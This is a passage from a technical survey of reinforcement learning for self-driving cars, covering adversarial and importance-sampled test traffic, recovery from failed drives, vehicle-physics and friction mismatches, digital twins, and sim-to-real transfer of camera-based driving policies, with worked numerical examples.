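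In tests of Baidu Apollo, a complete automated driving system, the search found 84 per cent of the safety-critical scenarios, substantially more than random testing did. It found 97 per cent of the crashes and 92 per cent of the near-crashes. The overall figure is lower than both, so it presumably also covers milder situations. Zhou measured how well the search finds failures but did not use those failures to retrain the driving system.

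Many crashes are recorded only in a written report and perhaps a sketch. *CrashAgent* (2025) uses language models that can also read images to turn such reports into a road layout and a script for each vehicle. This method can therefore supply unusual road layouts as well as the interactions that went wrong on them.

### Adversarial traffic

Scripts and crash records contain only dangers that someone has already noticed. Adversarial methods search for new ones by training the other cars to make the tested policy fail. *CRASH* (Kulkarni, Zhang and Behl, 2024) uses deep RL in this way to stress-test motion planners, which choose the car's path. In the method's basic form, the other car earns a reward when the tested car crashes, so it learns by trial and error which manoeuvres the planner handles badly.

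*From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) measures what a policy gains from training against such traffic. It also tests two refinements: using only situations that the policy could in principle survive, and choosing them by how much the policy can still learn from them. One set of test scenarios gave these results:

| Training traffic | Crash rate (%) | Route completed (%) | Steps until the crash rate fell below 16% |
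| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replayed recordings | 18.7 ± 2.7 | 73.7 | not reached |
| Adversarial, unfiltered | 16.0 ± 1.3 | 75.7 | 950,000 |
| Adversarial, solvable only | 14.8 ± 2.6 | 77.8 | 693,000 |
| Adversarial, chosen by learnability | 11.8 ± 1.8 | 79.3 | 564,000 |

The difference in crash rate between unfiltered and solvable traffic is smaller than the variation between runs, so it does not show on its own that the filter helps. The faster training is better evidence. Choosing scenarios by learnability made a clearer difference, but the car still crashed in about one run in eight.

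These policies trained for only about a million steps. In a later comparison, a similar curriculum raised the score of a policy that had already trained for 100 billion steps only from 58.5 to 58.8 out of 100. Choosing good examples may matter most early in training.

### Impossible and unavoidable situations

An adversary rewarded only for crashes will find some that no driver could prevent. For example, a pedestrian might step out 10 m in front of a car travelling at 50 km/h. Braking at 8 m/s², the car needs 12 m to stop, even if it reacts instantly. If it cannot swerve either, the driving policy gets the same penalty whatever it does, so it either learns nothing useful or learns to stay far away from everybody. An adversary may also exploit the simulator with movements that are impossible in reality, such as a car jumping sideways into the next lane.

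One answer is to accept only situations that can be driven safely. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (2025) defines a scenario as potentially safe if every vehicle in it has some safe way to drive. If a policy crashes in such a scenario, its developers have reason to suspect that the policy is at fault. The traffic replayed by Osiński and colleagues meets a similar condition automatically, because the original driver got through it.

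Whether the agent can avoid the crash depends on when the scenario begins. If the agent takes control 10 m from the pedestrian, the crash is unavoidable. If it takes control several seconds earlier, it can pass the parked vehicles at 30 km/h and stop within 8.5 m, including half a second to react. A filter based only on the last moment would discard the scenario, and the agent would not learn from it to slow down.

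A scenario can be escapable but unrealistic, so other methods check for plausibility. *RCG* (2025) scores adversarial scenarios by how closely they resemble real crashes. Crash datasets are usually small and record little more than the time of the crash and who was involved, so RCG's developers added approximate labels to some of the examples. *CrashSim*, the method in *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026), looks up real crashes that match the current scene and uses them to guide the simulated drivers.

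A simulated scenario can resemble a real crash and still be impossible to avoid, since some real crashes were unavoidable for the car that was hit. Training scenarios therefore need to be checked for both realism and avoidability. A test meant to estimate a car's crash rate should keep the unavoidable cases, because they happen on real roads too.

### Weighted sampling

Adversarial traffic shows how a policy can fail, but not how often it would fail in real traffic. A policy that crashes in 5 per cent of adversarial runs might be an excellent driver or a terrible one. With importance sampling, testers make dangerous events more frequent, then weight the results to correct for the change. If an event has probability *p* in real traffic and the tester raises it to *q*, each occurrence is weighted by *p*/*q*.

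Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, applied this to simulated motorway driving. Once per second, every surrounding car chooses among 33 manoeuvres: a lane change to either side or one of 31 accelerations. The probabilities come from recorded driving in Michigan. For each manoeuvre, the program multiplies its natural probability by the estimated chance that it would lead to a crash with the tested car. The researchers call the product its criticality. At a dangerous moment, the program changes the behaviour of only the one car with the highest total criticality. With *c* for criticality, scaled so that it adds up to 1 over all of that car's manoeuvres, the new probability is

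$$q = \varepsilon\,p + (1-\varepsilon)\,c$$

The table works this through for a car in the next lane, with invented probabilities, three manoeuvres instead of 33, and *ε* = 0.5:

| Manoeuvre | Natural probability *p* | Chance of a crash | Criticality before scaling | New probability *q* | Weight *p*/*q* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drives on normally | 0.9989 | 0 | 0 | 0.4995 | 2.0 |
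| Brakes hard | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.00001 | 0.167 | 0.006 |
| Cuts in | 0.0001 | 0.2 | 0.00002 | 0.333 | 0.0003 |

In 10,000 simulated encounters, cutting in causes about 667 crashes and hard braking about 17. The weights reduce these to 0.2 and 0.1 crashes, which gives 0.3 per 10,000 encounters, or 3 in 100,000. This equals the natural rate, which is the sum of the two criticalities. With the natural probabilities, the tester would expect one crash in about 33,000 encounters. Cutting in accounts for about 98 per cent of the crashes in the raw count, and the weights correct this to its true share of two thirds.

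The term *εp* guards against errors in the estimated chance of a crash. The program has to predict how the tested car will react, and it may wrongly rate a manoeuvre as harmless. Without *εp*, it would never select that manoeuvre, and the test would miss any crashes that follow from it. With *ε* = 0.5, the manoeuvre keeps at least half its natural probability, and no single choice gets a weight above 2.

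Feng and colleagues tested two driving systems and had to alter only 1.7 per cent of nearby cars' manoeuvres for one and 1.5 per cent for the other. The safer system, trained by RL, crashed in 4.6 per cent of 400 m test drives in the altered traffic, or about once every 9 km. In natural traffic, it crashed about once every 2.5 million km. Estimating its crash rate to the same precision took 23,200 test drives in altered traffic instead of 141 million in natural traffic, about 6,000 times fewer. The other system needed about 500 times fewer.

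Crashes became almost 300,000 times more frequent for the safer system, but the saving was much smaller because crashes carry unequal weights, and a few heavily weighted ones can dominate the estimate.

The method also excludes impossible manoeuvres, because a manoeuvre with a natural probability of zero also has a criticality of zero. But what counts as possible then depends on the recordings. Feng and colleagues used only recordings of motorway driving in daylight on dry roads, and the 33 choices do not include driving the wrong way.

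The correction is accurate only if *p* is. If people cut in twice as often as the model assumes, the estimate for that type of crash is half what it should be. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* presents a traffic model called NeuralNDE that aims to match the rate, type and severity of real crashes as well as normal driving. The paper adds that people may drive differently around an automated car, which would change *p*.

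### Dense reinforcement learning

The 2021 method worked out the danger of most manoeuvres by combining simple cases of one car following another. In 2023, Feng and colleagues published a more general method in *Nature*, called dense reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns when the surrounding cars should do something dangerous. Almost all traffic is uneventful, so training this network runs into the noise problem that Liu and Feng describe. Dense reinforcement learning removes the uneventful states from the training data and joins up the critical ones that remain. The assumption that ordinary steps can be ignored is much safer here, because the network is learning to create danger and can learn nothing about that from an empty road.

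The researchers tested real automated cars among virtual traffic at Mcity, an artificial town for vehicle tests in Ann Arbor, and on a motorway test track in Ypsilanti. University of Michigan Engineering's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023) reports a 99.99 per cent reduction in test distance, a factor of 10,000, but its headline gives a factor of one thousand. A test that would otherwise take 100 million km would take 10,000 km by the first figure and 100,000 km by the second.

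This is strong evidence for faster testing but no evidence of better driving, because the trained network controlled the other cars. The study also covered only some of the factors that make situations rare. According to NSF's *Researchers leverage AI to accelerate driverless vehicle testing*, it concentrated on moving objects and road geometry, with weather as a possible extension.

Using the same idea to train a driver requires more care. If other cars cut in at every third encounter and nobody corrects for that frequency, the policy may learn to expect cut-ins everywhere and leave enormous gaps. Liu and Feng warn in their preprint *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) that overestimating dangerous behaviour makes a car too cautious, while underestimating it leads to unexpected failures.

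### Retrying failed drives

A policy can also meet a difficult situation many times and still not learn to handle it. *CounterPlay* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example, although the failure in question, hesitation, was common rather than rare. It took a policy already trained for 100 billion steps of self-play and tested it on 1,000 street scenes with a lot of interaction, each in eight kinds of traffic. The policy ran out of time in 23 per cent of the runs, typically because it kept giving way or never decided to go. Another billion steps of self-play fixed only 4.9 per cent of these failures.

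CounterPlay goes back to before the mistake and tries something else:

1. When a car fails, the program looks through stored states from up to six seconds earlier. It picks the latest one at which the critic's estimate was still above the halfway point between its highest value and its value at the failure. If the estimate fell from 0.8 to 0.2, the retry starts at the last stored state with at least 0.5.
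2. It restores the whole scene and lets the car try again in five driving styles, from cautious to aggressive, while the other cars react.
3. It accepts a retry only if the car reaches its goal safely and causes no new or earlier accident for anyone else, compared with a rerun in the original style.
4. It repeats the best retry with new random numbers and discards it if it fails this time.
5. It trains the policy to drive the same way in its normal style.

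The program found an acceptable retry for 41 per cent of the starting points it searched, and 88 per cent of these passed the repeat. The table compares the result with the same amount of extra self-play, in per cent:

| | Extra self-play | CounterPlay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Timeouts repaired | 4.9 | 45.9 |
| At-fault collisions repaired | 30.0 | 38.9 |
| Earlier successes kept | 96.3 | 95.1 |
| At-fault collision rate afterwards | 2.2 | 2.6 |

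Most of the improvement comes from the policy hesitating less. With CounterPlay, the at-fault collision rate fell from 3.8 to 2.6 per cent, but extra self-play lowered it slightly more. Wei and colleagues also tested a simpler way to reduce hesitation, which was to train the policy to copy its own aggressive style. Its score rose almost as much as with CounterPlay, but it caused collisions in 4.5 per cent of runs.

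Restarting early enough and changing style both improved the score. The full method scored 66.6, compared with only 59.8 when retries kept the original style. Always restarting one second before the failure gave 62.8, probably because that often left too little time to change the outcome.

Randomly chosen scenes are a better guide to how much the training harms ordinary driving. In those scenes, the policy failed 2.8 per cent of the tasks it had previously completed after training with CounterPlay, compared with 0.8 per cent after extra self-play. CounterPlay also fixed two thirds of the timeouts, so the policy completed many more tasks overall. A developer would still want to know which tasks it newly failed, because a new failure on a common manoeuvre could matter more than several fixed timeouts. All of these results come from simulation.

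### Near misses and a test on a real car

Henry Liu, who directs Mcity, calls this kind of loss the seesaw problem. After developers train a system to fix one fault, another side of the same fault or a new one appears later. In University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* (2026), Liu argues that training works better when it includes near misses as well as crashes.

This is plausible given how RL works. If every attempt at a situation ends in a crash, the critic learns to predict one, and PPO has no action that turned out better than predicted to reinforce. A single near miss provides such an action. Near misses are also far easier to collect, since they occurred a thousand times as often as crashes in the Michigan simulations.

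According to the university, training on both improved a vehicle's safety performance by 90 per cent in tests at Mcity, though the same article elsewhere says "up to 90%". This goes further than the simulation studies because the university reports a gain from rare-event training at a physical test site. But it gives no crash rates from before and after the training, and no figure for ordinary driving, where the seesaw problem would show. In the 2023 tests at Mcity, a real car drove among virtual traffic. If the researchers used the same setup again, the tests checked the new manoeuvres with real tyres and brakes, but not whether the car's cameras would have spotted the danger in time.

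## Vehicle physics in simulation and on the road

When a policy turns the steering wheel, the simulator calculates where the car goes next. If the real car responds differently enough, a policy that drives well in simulation can fail to follow a bend on a real road, even if it is given the exact position of everything around it.

### The bicycle model

The simplest common model of a car is the kinematic bicycle model. It merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into one, and assumes that neither slips sideways. The car's state consists of the position (*x*, *y*) of its rear axle, its heading *θ*, its speed *v* and its steering angle *γ*. The policy chooses an acceleration *a* and a steering rate *ω*, and after a time step Δ*t* the new state is

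$$\begin{aligned}
x_{t+1} &= x_t + \Delta t\, v_t \cos\theta_t \\
y_{t+1} &= y_t + \Delta t\, v_t \sin\theta_t \\
\theta_{t+1} &= \theta_t + \Delta t\, \frac{v_t}{L} \tan\gamma_t \\
v_{t+1} &= v_t + \Delta t\, a_t \\
\gamma_{t+1} &= \gamma_t + \Delta t\, \omega_t
\end{aligned}$$

where *L* is the wheelbase, the distance between the axles. Take a car with a wheelbase of 2.6 m that drives at 10 m/s with its front wheels turned by 7.4 degrees. In a tenth of a second it moves 1 m and turns by 0.05 radians, or 2.9 degrees. If it keeps the wheels at that angle, it follows a circle of radius *L*/tan *γ*, which is 20 m.

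The formula for the radius does not include speed, so at 25 m/s (90 km/h) the simulated car would follow the same 20 m circle. Its sideways acceleration would be 31 m/s², more than three times what tyres with a friction coefficient of 1 can provide. A cap on sideways acceleration prevents this. Gigaflow's cap of 4 m/s² would limit the car to 8.9 m/s on this bend, well below what good tyres allow on a dry road.

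### Wheels, suspension and tyres

A game engine calculates the forces on each wheel instead. PhysX, the physics engine behind Unity's wheels and the older versions of CARLA, goes through these stages, according to NVIDIA's *Vehicles*:

1. It looks straight down from each wheel to find the road surface.
2. It calculates how far the suspension spring is compressed and how hard the spring pushes. This also gives the load on the tyre.
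3. It calculates the tyre's slip, which is the mismatch between how the wheel turns and points and how it actually moves over the ground.
4. It converts the slip into a force and limits that force to roughly the load times the friction coefficient.
5. It adds up the forces from all the wheels and updates the car's speed, rotation and position.

The springs make short time steps necessary. NVIDIA recommends keeping the following ratio above 5, where *m* is the mass resting on a spring and *k* the spring's stiffness:

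$$\alpha = \frac{1}{\Delta t}\sqrt{\frac{m}{k}}$$

For a spring with a stiffness of 37,500 N/m that carries 375 kg, a quarter of a typical car's mass, *α* is 1 with steps of 0.1 seconds and 10 with steps of 0.01 seconds. The longer step would almost certainly make the simulated car unstable. CARLA's *Synchrony and time-step* describes the usual solution: split each simulation step into up to ten physics steps of at most 0.01 seconds. A policy can then make ten decisions per second while the physics runs at a hundred steps per second. CARLA's tests show errors in the car's speed and vertical acceleration when the physics steps are longer.

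Game engines still simplify wheels a great deal. Unity models each wheel as a single ray pointing down through its centre. A wheel that meets a kerb therefore sinks into it and then pops up when its centre crosses the edge, as Unity's *Introduction to Wheel colliders* explains. This matters little if touching the kerb counts as a crash, as it did in the Gelnhausen simulation, but it would matter for a delivery van that has to park with two wheels on the pavement.

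The tyre model also needs a curve that relates slip to force. In Unity's *Wheel collider friction*, the force rises with slip to a maximum, then falls and levels off at a lower value once the wheel slides or spins. NVIDIA gives an example in which grip drops to 60 per cent of its maximum, but recommends a flat curve as a starting point. With a flat curve, a car that locks its wheels under braking loses no grip. From 50 km/h with a friction coefficient of 1, it would stop in 9.8 m, compared with 16.4 m if grip fell to 60 per cent. Training with the flat curve gives a policy no incentive to avoid locking the wheels, so it would depend on the real car's anti-lock brakes to prevent locking.

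### The friction limit

On a bend of radius *r*, a car of mass *m* needs a sideways force of *mv*²/*r*. On a flat road, its tyres can supply at most *μmg*, where *μ* is the friction coefficient and *g* is 9.81 m/s². Setting the two equal gives the highest possible speed:

$$v = \sqrt{\mu g r}$$

The mass cancels out. On a bend with a 20 m radius, the limit is 14.0 m/s (50 km/h) with *μ* = 1.0 and 11.7 m/s (42 km/h) with *μ* = 0.7. On ice with *μ* = 0.1, it is 4.4 m/s (16 km/h).

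Suppose a policy has learned in a simulator with *μ* = 1.0 to take this bend at 14.0 m/s. On a road with *μ* = 0.7, the tightest curve the tyres can hold at that speed has a radius of 28.6 m. After one second in the bend, the car is 1.4 m outside its intended path. On the 5.5 m example street, that puts it in the oncoming lane or over the kerb, depending on which way the road bends.

Braking in a bend uses the same grip as turning. In the simplest model, the sideways and braking forces add as perpendicular vectors, and their combined size cannot exceed *μmg*. A car that uses 80 per cent of its grip to turn therefore has 60 per cent left for braking. The kinematic bicycle model leaves out this limit, so a policy trained with it can learn to brake at full strength in a bend.

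### Delay and other mismatches

Real steering and brakes take time to respond. With an actuator delay of 0.2 seconds, a car at 11 m/s covers 2.2 m before it starts to turn. If it then steers as planned through a right-angle bend, it comes out 2.2 m too far to the outside, almost a full lane on the example street. The same delay adds 2.2 m to its stopping distance. At a parking speed of 1 m/s, the error would be only 20 cm, so the delay can go unnoticed in slow tests.

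A policy that observes the car's position can correct the error, but each correction also takes effect late. The policy steers right, detects no change, and steers further right. When the car responds, it turns too much and the policy has to steer back. At higher speeds, these overcorrections can grow until the car swings from side to side.

The table gives an example of each of the main mismatches, for a car that weighs 1,500 kg and a bend with a radius of 20 m:

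| Mismatch | Example | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steering ratio | the wheels turn 10 per cent less than commanded | the car follows a radius of 22.2 m |
| Delay | 0.2 s at 11 m/s | the command takes effect 2.2 m late |
| Load | 400 kg of passengers and luggage | the same brake force slows the car 21 per cent less |
| Tyres | 20 per cent less sideways stiffness | the tyres need a 25 per cent larger slip angle for the same force |
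| Road surface | *μ* falls from 1.0 to 0.7 | the speed limit set by grip falls from 14.0 to 11.7 m/s |
| Slope | with *μ* = 0.7, the road tilts 5 per cent towards the outside | the limit falls from 11.7 to 11.1 m/s |

Steering errors can be much larger than 10 per cent if a policy outputs a fraction of the maximum steering angle. CARLA's source code sets a default maximum of 70 degrees. If steering is proportional to the command, an output of 0.1 turns the simulated wheels by 7 degrees and the car follows a curve with a radius of about 21 m. On a real car with a maximum of 35 degrees, the same output gives a radius of about 43 m. Rescaling the command easily removes this error, but errors in grip are harder to correct because grip changes from one street to the next.

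In Lin and Sun (2025), *Revealing the Challenges of Sim-to-Real Transfer in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the general problem has a compact definition. The simulator and the real world share the same states *s* and actions *a*, but for some of them the probabilities of the next state *s*′ differ:

$$P_{\text{sim}}(s' \mid s, a) \neq P_{\text{real}}(s' \mid s, a)$$

Lin and Sun point out that this often happens because the state leaves out something important, such as whether the ground is dry or covered in snow. They also say that CARLA does not fully capture changes in grip between tyres and road, which makes policies unstable on slippery surfaces. Their own experiments did not involve cars.

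### Measuring the car

One remedy is system identification, which means measuring the real car and copying its values into the simulator. Engineers can weigh the car and measure its wheelbase directly. For tyre stiffness or delay, they record a drive, replay the same commands in the simulator and adjust the values *ξ* until the simulated motion matches the recording as closely as possible:

$$\min_{\xi} \sum_t \left\| s_t^{\text{real}} - s_t^{\text{sim}}(\xi) \right\|^2$$

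CARLA lets users change the tyre friction, mass, drag, engine torque and steering response of each vehicle. According to CARLA's *Control and monitor vehicle physics*, these changes last only until the program ends, so a training script that doesn't set them again will train with the default car. CARLA can also leave the physics calculation to CarSim, which models the suspension and tyres in detail, or to Chrono, an open-source physics engine (corkyw10, 2021, *CARLA 0.9.12 Release*). If a Chrono vehicle hits something, CARLA's own physics takes over.

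Voogd, Allamaa and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simulation to Real World Autonomous Driving using Digital Twin*, tested the approach on a small electric car called the Simrod. Their digital twin, a detailed simulation of that particular car, had 15 degrees of freedom and used values identified from the real vehicle. The policy had to follow a given path. Its inputs were the car's speed, its sideways distance and angle from the path, and where it would be over the next ten steps if it kept steering the same way. The policy controlled only the steering rate, while a conventional controller handled the speed. The reward multiplied scores for heading, position and smooth steering, so a very poor score on any one brought the total close to zero.

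Training began on simulated paths. When the policy stopped improving, the researchers switched to paths recorded in a real car park, and the reward dropped sharply before recovering. They also randomly varied the car's mass, centre of gravity, wheelbase, suspension and tyre stiffness. The detailed model took 11.7 hours to run 100,000 steps, compared with 42 minutes for a bicycle model.

The table shows the average distance from the path. All three policies ran in the detailed simulator and then on the real car in a closed car park in Leuven.

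| Training | Error in simulation | Error on the real car |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bicycle model, with recorded paths | 17.5 cm | 49 cm |
| Digital twin, simulated paths only | 62.1 cm | 52.5 cm |
| Digital twin, with recorded paths | 26.3 cm | 35 cm |

The policy trained with the bicycle model did best in simulation, but its error almost tripled on the real car, so a developer who chose by simulation score would have picked the wrong policy. The digital twin's advantage is somewhat uncertain, because there were only four real paths and the bicycle-model policy has results for only three. On those three, the digital-twin policy's error averaged 34 cm and the bicycle-model policy's averaged 49 cm, but the bicycle-model policy was 2 cm better on one path. The steering wheel also locked at random in several trials. Voogd and colleagues conclude that a more detailed model is necessary, and note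 that Truong and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion in a study of navigation.

Even the best result, an average error of 35 cm, would be too inaccurate for the example street, because it would use up most of the 48 cm a car has to spare on each side. Measured values also go out of date when the tyres wear, passengers get in or it starts to rain.

### Better predictions and better policies

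Detailed physics can be too slow for reinforcement learning. In *Dynamics Distillation for Efficient and Transferable Control Learning*, Gu, Chitta and colleagues (2026) tried to train a policy directly in BeamNG.tech, a simulator with very detailed vehicle physics, and managed about two steps per second. They therefore recorded eight hours of a person driving in BeamNG.tech and used the data to train faster models that predict how the car will move. Training policies with these models ran at about 6,000 steps per second. They then tested the policies in BeamNG.tech as a stand-in for the real world.

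One study compared a bicycle model, a model with tyre forces, and a neural network with no built-in physics. Each policy drove a 2.8 km race track. One version of the policy observed only the vehicle's speed, and the other observed its forward speed, sideways speed and rate of turn.

| Model used in training | Prediction error after 1 s | Distance from path, speed only | Distance from path, full motion | Steering change per step, full motion |
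| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bicycle | 54 cm | 26 cm | 9 cm | 0.018 |
| Tyre forces | 33 cm | 10 cm | 9 cm | 0.007 |
| Neural network | 21 cm | 50 cm | 9 cm | 0.034 |

The last column gives the average change in the steering command, on a scale from −1 to 1. The neural network predicted the car's motion best, but the policy trained with it had the jerkiest steering. Gu and colleagues suspect the policy had learned to exploit small errors in the network's predictions. A test on recorded drives would not reveal this problem, because the recordings contain only the manoeuvres the human driver chose.

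The choice of observations mattered at least as much as the choice of vehicle model. A policy that observes only the car's speed cannot distinguish forward motion from sideways sliding. With full motion data, even the policy trained with the no-slip bicycle model kept the car within 9 cm of the path on average.

### Randomising the dynamics

Dynamics randomisation does not require one accurate set of values. At the start of each episode, the simulator draws the car's properties *ξ*, such as its mass, grip and steering response, from a chosen range *p*(*ξ*). Training then looks for the policy *π* with the best average return *G* over the whole range:

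$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p(\xi)}\big[\,G(\pi, \xi)\,\big]$$

Ideally, the real car then behaves like another sample from the range. If the policy cannot observe the sampled values, as with the hidden steering gains in the Tartu study, it must either drive in a way that works for all of them or infer them from the car's behaviour.

Training across a range of friction values usually makes the policy more cautious. If *μ* varies between 0.7 and 1.0 and the policy cannot detect it before a bend with a 20 m radius, the highest speed that is always safe is 11.7 m/s. On a dry road, that is 16 per cent slower than the tyres would allow. Because training maximises average reward, the policy might instead learn to drive faster on every road and crash on the few most slippery ones, unless the crash penalty is high enough.

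Gu and colleagues measured the benefit of training on simulated ice by adding seven patches of ice to their race track. For their tyre-force model with a learned correction, a policy trained only on asphalt covered 40 per cent of the track on average before losing control, while one also trained on simulated ice covered 83 per cent. For the neural-network model, training on ice raised the average from 19 to 59 per cent. Results varied a lot between the ten runs.

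They also tried telling the policy which surface it was on, but this cut the distance from 83 to 29 per cent with the tyre-force model and from 59 to 54 per cent with the neural network. Their explanation is that a policy given the label relies on the simulated ice behaving exactly as it did in training, while a policy without it has to respond to the sliding.

Randomisation covers only what the designer thinks to vary. If the simulator varies mass and grip but always responds instantly, the policy isn't trained to handle delay. In a test on a real Volkswagen, randomising the dynamics gave weak results.

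### Separating planning from control

A conventional controller can also handle the car's physics. The policy decides where the car should go, and the controller works out the steering and pedal commands to get that particular car there. *Sim2Real-AD* uses a simple form of this, in which an "action bridge" converts the policy's output into curvature and speed commands for a Ford van.

Steinecker, Bienemann and colleagues (2025) developed a more elaborate version at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich, described in *Dynamics-Decoupled Trajectory Alignment*. While the real car drives, an onboard computer simulates a virtual car with the same bicycle model as in training. The policy drives the virtual car, and the real car follows it.

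The researchers first trained a policy with TD3, an RL algorithm for continuous actions such as an exact acceleration. TD3 trains two critics to estimate the value of each action and uses the lower estimate, because a single critic tends to overrate some actions. The simulated car followed random paths whose curvature drifted but tended to return to an average. The researchers added noise to the points along each path and started the car slightly out of position. The reward function added points for progress up to the permitted speed and deducted points for leaving the path, speeding and abrupt control. The policy could accelerate or brake at no more than 2 m/s² and turn the front wheels at no more than 0.5 radians per second.

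This policy produced only one action at a time, which does not show where the car will be a few seconds later. The researchers therefore used distillation, which means training a second network to imitate the first. From a million examples of the policy's driving, the second network learned to output 40 pairs of acceleration and steering rate, one for each tenth of a second over the next four seconds. It predicts ten pairs at a time and uses them to predict the next ten. Training minimised the difference between the correct positions and headings *p* and the predicted ones *p̂*:

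$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t=0}^{39} 0.8^t \,\lVert p_t - \hat p_t \rVert^2$$

The first second carries 89 per cent of the total weight, and the last step counts less than a five-thousandth as much as the first. This weighting makes sense because the virtual car normally carries out only the first pair before the network makes a new prediction. The rest of the trajectory is the car's planned path, which a separate program could check for collisions.

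A Stanley controller, named after a Stanford robot car, steers the real vehicle along the virtual car's path. In its basic form, it sets the steering angle *δ* from the difference in heading *ψ* and the sideways distance *e* from the path:

$$\delta = \psi + \arctan\left(\frac{k\,e}{v}\right)$$

With *k* = 1 per second, a 20 cm error adds 1.1 degrees of steering at 10 m/s and 5.7 degrees at 2 m/s. The correction is smaller at higher speeds, where the same steering angle moves the car sideways much faster.

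The real car also has to keep pace with the virtual one. It aims for the place where the virtual car was one step, or 0.1 seconds, earlier. Its acceleration is

$$a_{\text{real}} = a_{\text{virtual}} + 1.5\,\Delta\sigma + 1.0\,\Delta v$$

where Δ*σ* is how far it is behind that point in metres and Δ*v* is how much slower it is than the virtual car was there. A car that is 20 cm behind and 0.1 m/s too slow accelerates by an extra 0.4 m/s².

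If the real car falls behind where the virtual car was two steps earlier, the virtual car waits by skipping its next update, which Steinecker and colleagues call a freeze step. If the real car overtakes the virtual one, the virtual car makes two updates at once, a fast-forward step. These limits give the real car 2.2 m of room at 11 m/s but only 20 cm at 1 m/s. The smaller margin at low speed helps explain why freeze steps occurred as the car set off and fast-forward steps just before it stopped.

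### Tests of the method on real cars

Steinecker and colleagues tested the method on a 1.9 km route in a closed, fully paved area at up to 40 km/h. A person had driven the route beforehand, and the system had to reproduce that drive's path and speed. The table gives the differences between the real and the virtual car:

| | Mean | Maximum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sideways | 2.9 cm | 18.5 cm |
| Along the path | 6.8 cm | 50.0 cm |
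| Speed | 0.11 m/s | 0.71 m/s |

All three maxima occurred as the car set off. After that, the sideways error stayed below 10 cm.

This is good evidence that a real car can closely follow a plan made with a very simple vehicle model. But the errors do not measure how well the policy drove. If the virtual car had cut a corner by half a metre, the real one would have cut it too, and the sideways error could still have been 3 cm. The researchers did not assess the policy's driving, because they consider it independent of the transfer method. The test had no traffic, and the car got its position from high-precision satellite navigation and motion sensors instead of finding the road with cameras.

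The researchers describe the method as robust to changes in tyres, friction and weather, but this one test did not vary them. On ice, the virtual car would drive round the bend while the real one slid straight on. The policy would not respond to the slide, because it plans from the virtual car's state. The researchers acknowledge that the method may fail when the two cars behave very differently, as in a drift. They suggest restarting the virtual car from the real one's position if the sideways gap becomes too large.

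In a later project, Steinecker, Trescher and colleagues (*MILER*, 2026) used the same method with a new policy on two cars weighing 1.8 and 2.5 tonnes. The cars covered 17.3 km of a test track with obstacles, hairpin bends and unpaved sections, at up to 33.6 km/h and without human intervention. In rain and fading light, the heavier car stopped early in its last lap when its sensors made a gap look too narrow to drive through.

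To isolate the effect of the vehicle, the team drove both cars on an easier track with identical views of the road from an HD map. Their paths were 7.8 cm apart on average and their speeds differed by 0.15 m/s. When each car used its own sensors, the differences grew to 12.4 cm and 0.32 m/s. Since the policy had trained with only the lighter car's wheelbase, the small difference with identical views is strong evidence that the controller can compensate for a change of vehicle.

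The team also removed the virtual car and applied the policy's commands directly to the heavier vehicle. The vehicle sometimes swung from side to side and reacted late, and in the first bend it drove towards an obstacle and stopped in front of it. Part of this failure may come from the wheelbase, which was 10 per cent longer than in training. Repeating the test with the lighter car would give a fairer comparison.

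None of this driving came close to the limit of grip on a dry road. The highest sideways acceleration of either car was 2.19 m/s², which requires a friction coefficient (*μ*) of 0.22. The policy could brake at no more than 2 m/s², with a gradual start, so it needed at least 21.4 m to stop from 30 km/h. With *μ* = 0.7, a car that brakes as hard as its tyres allow stops from that speed in about 5 m once the brakes take hold. If a child ran into the road 10 m ahead, the car could stop in time only if a separate emergency system took over from the policy.

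## Camera images in simulation and on the road

A camera-based policy trained in simulation has to choose its path on a real road from images unlike any it trained on, even if a good controller can then make the car follow that path closely. In *Learning to Drive from Simulation without Real World Labels*, Bewley, Rigley and colleagues (2018) tested such a policy at the British company Wayve. They trained a network to steer along simulated country roads, then put it unchanged in a real car on a private lane. The safety driver had to take over every 9 m on average, which is worse than the 23 m expected from keeping the wheel straight.

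### Why networks fail on real images

A neural network receives a small colour image of 134 × 84 pixels as a list of 33,768 numbers. Training adjusts the network until these numbers produce the right steering command, and it can settle on any pattern that works in the simulator. If simulated tarmac always has the same shade of grey, the network can find the road by its shade without using the kerbs. Real tarmac has patches, puddles and shadows, so the shade no longer identifies the road. The Wayve network's average steering error was 0.05 on simulated images and 0.265 on real ones, on a scale where 1 is full lock.

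Transfer also depends on the camera's angle. From a camera 1.5 m above the ground, a point on the road 20 m ahead lies 4.3 degrees below the horizon. If the real camera tilts down one degree more than the simulated one, that point appears where the simulator would draw a point 26 m ahead, and the policy will tend to turn and brake late. Careful mounting removes this error, but differences in light and road surface are harder to remove because they change along the route.

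### Visual domain randomisation

Domain randomisation varies the rendered images without making them realistic. The simulator changes the weather, light or textures, and adds blur and noise, while the correct steering command stays the same. A network that relies on one shade of grey then fails on most of its training images, but one that relies on the edges of the road still succeeds. The objective is the same as for randomised dynamics, except that *ξ* stands for the scene's appearance instead of the car's properties.

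In *Simulation-Based Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Autonomous Driving* (2019), a year before their work with recorded traffic, Osiński, Jakubowski and colleagues tested a simulator-trained driving policy on a full-size Volkswagen test car. They trained the policy with PPO in CARLA, in towns with no moving cars or pedestrians. It received one front-camera image, a version of that image with the road and its markings labelled, the car's speed and acceleration, and an instruction such as "turn left". It controlled only the steering, while a conventional controller held the speed constant. They rewarded the policy for following a reference path, and an episode failed if the car strayed more than 5 m from the path or hit something.

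The simulator switched between ten kinds of weather and two levels of rendering quality. The training program also added noise and blur to the images, changed their brightness and blanked out patches. The researchers matched the simulated camera position, steering limit and steering delay to the real car. Each model trained for roughly eight days on eight graphics processors, using about 100 million frames, or 115 days of simulated driving.

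### Ten models on real streets

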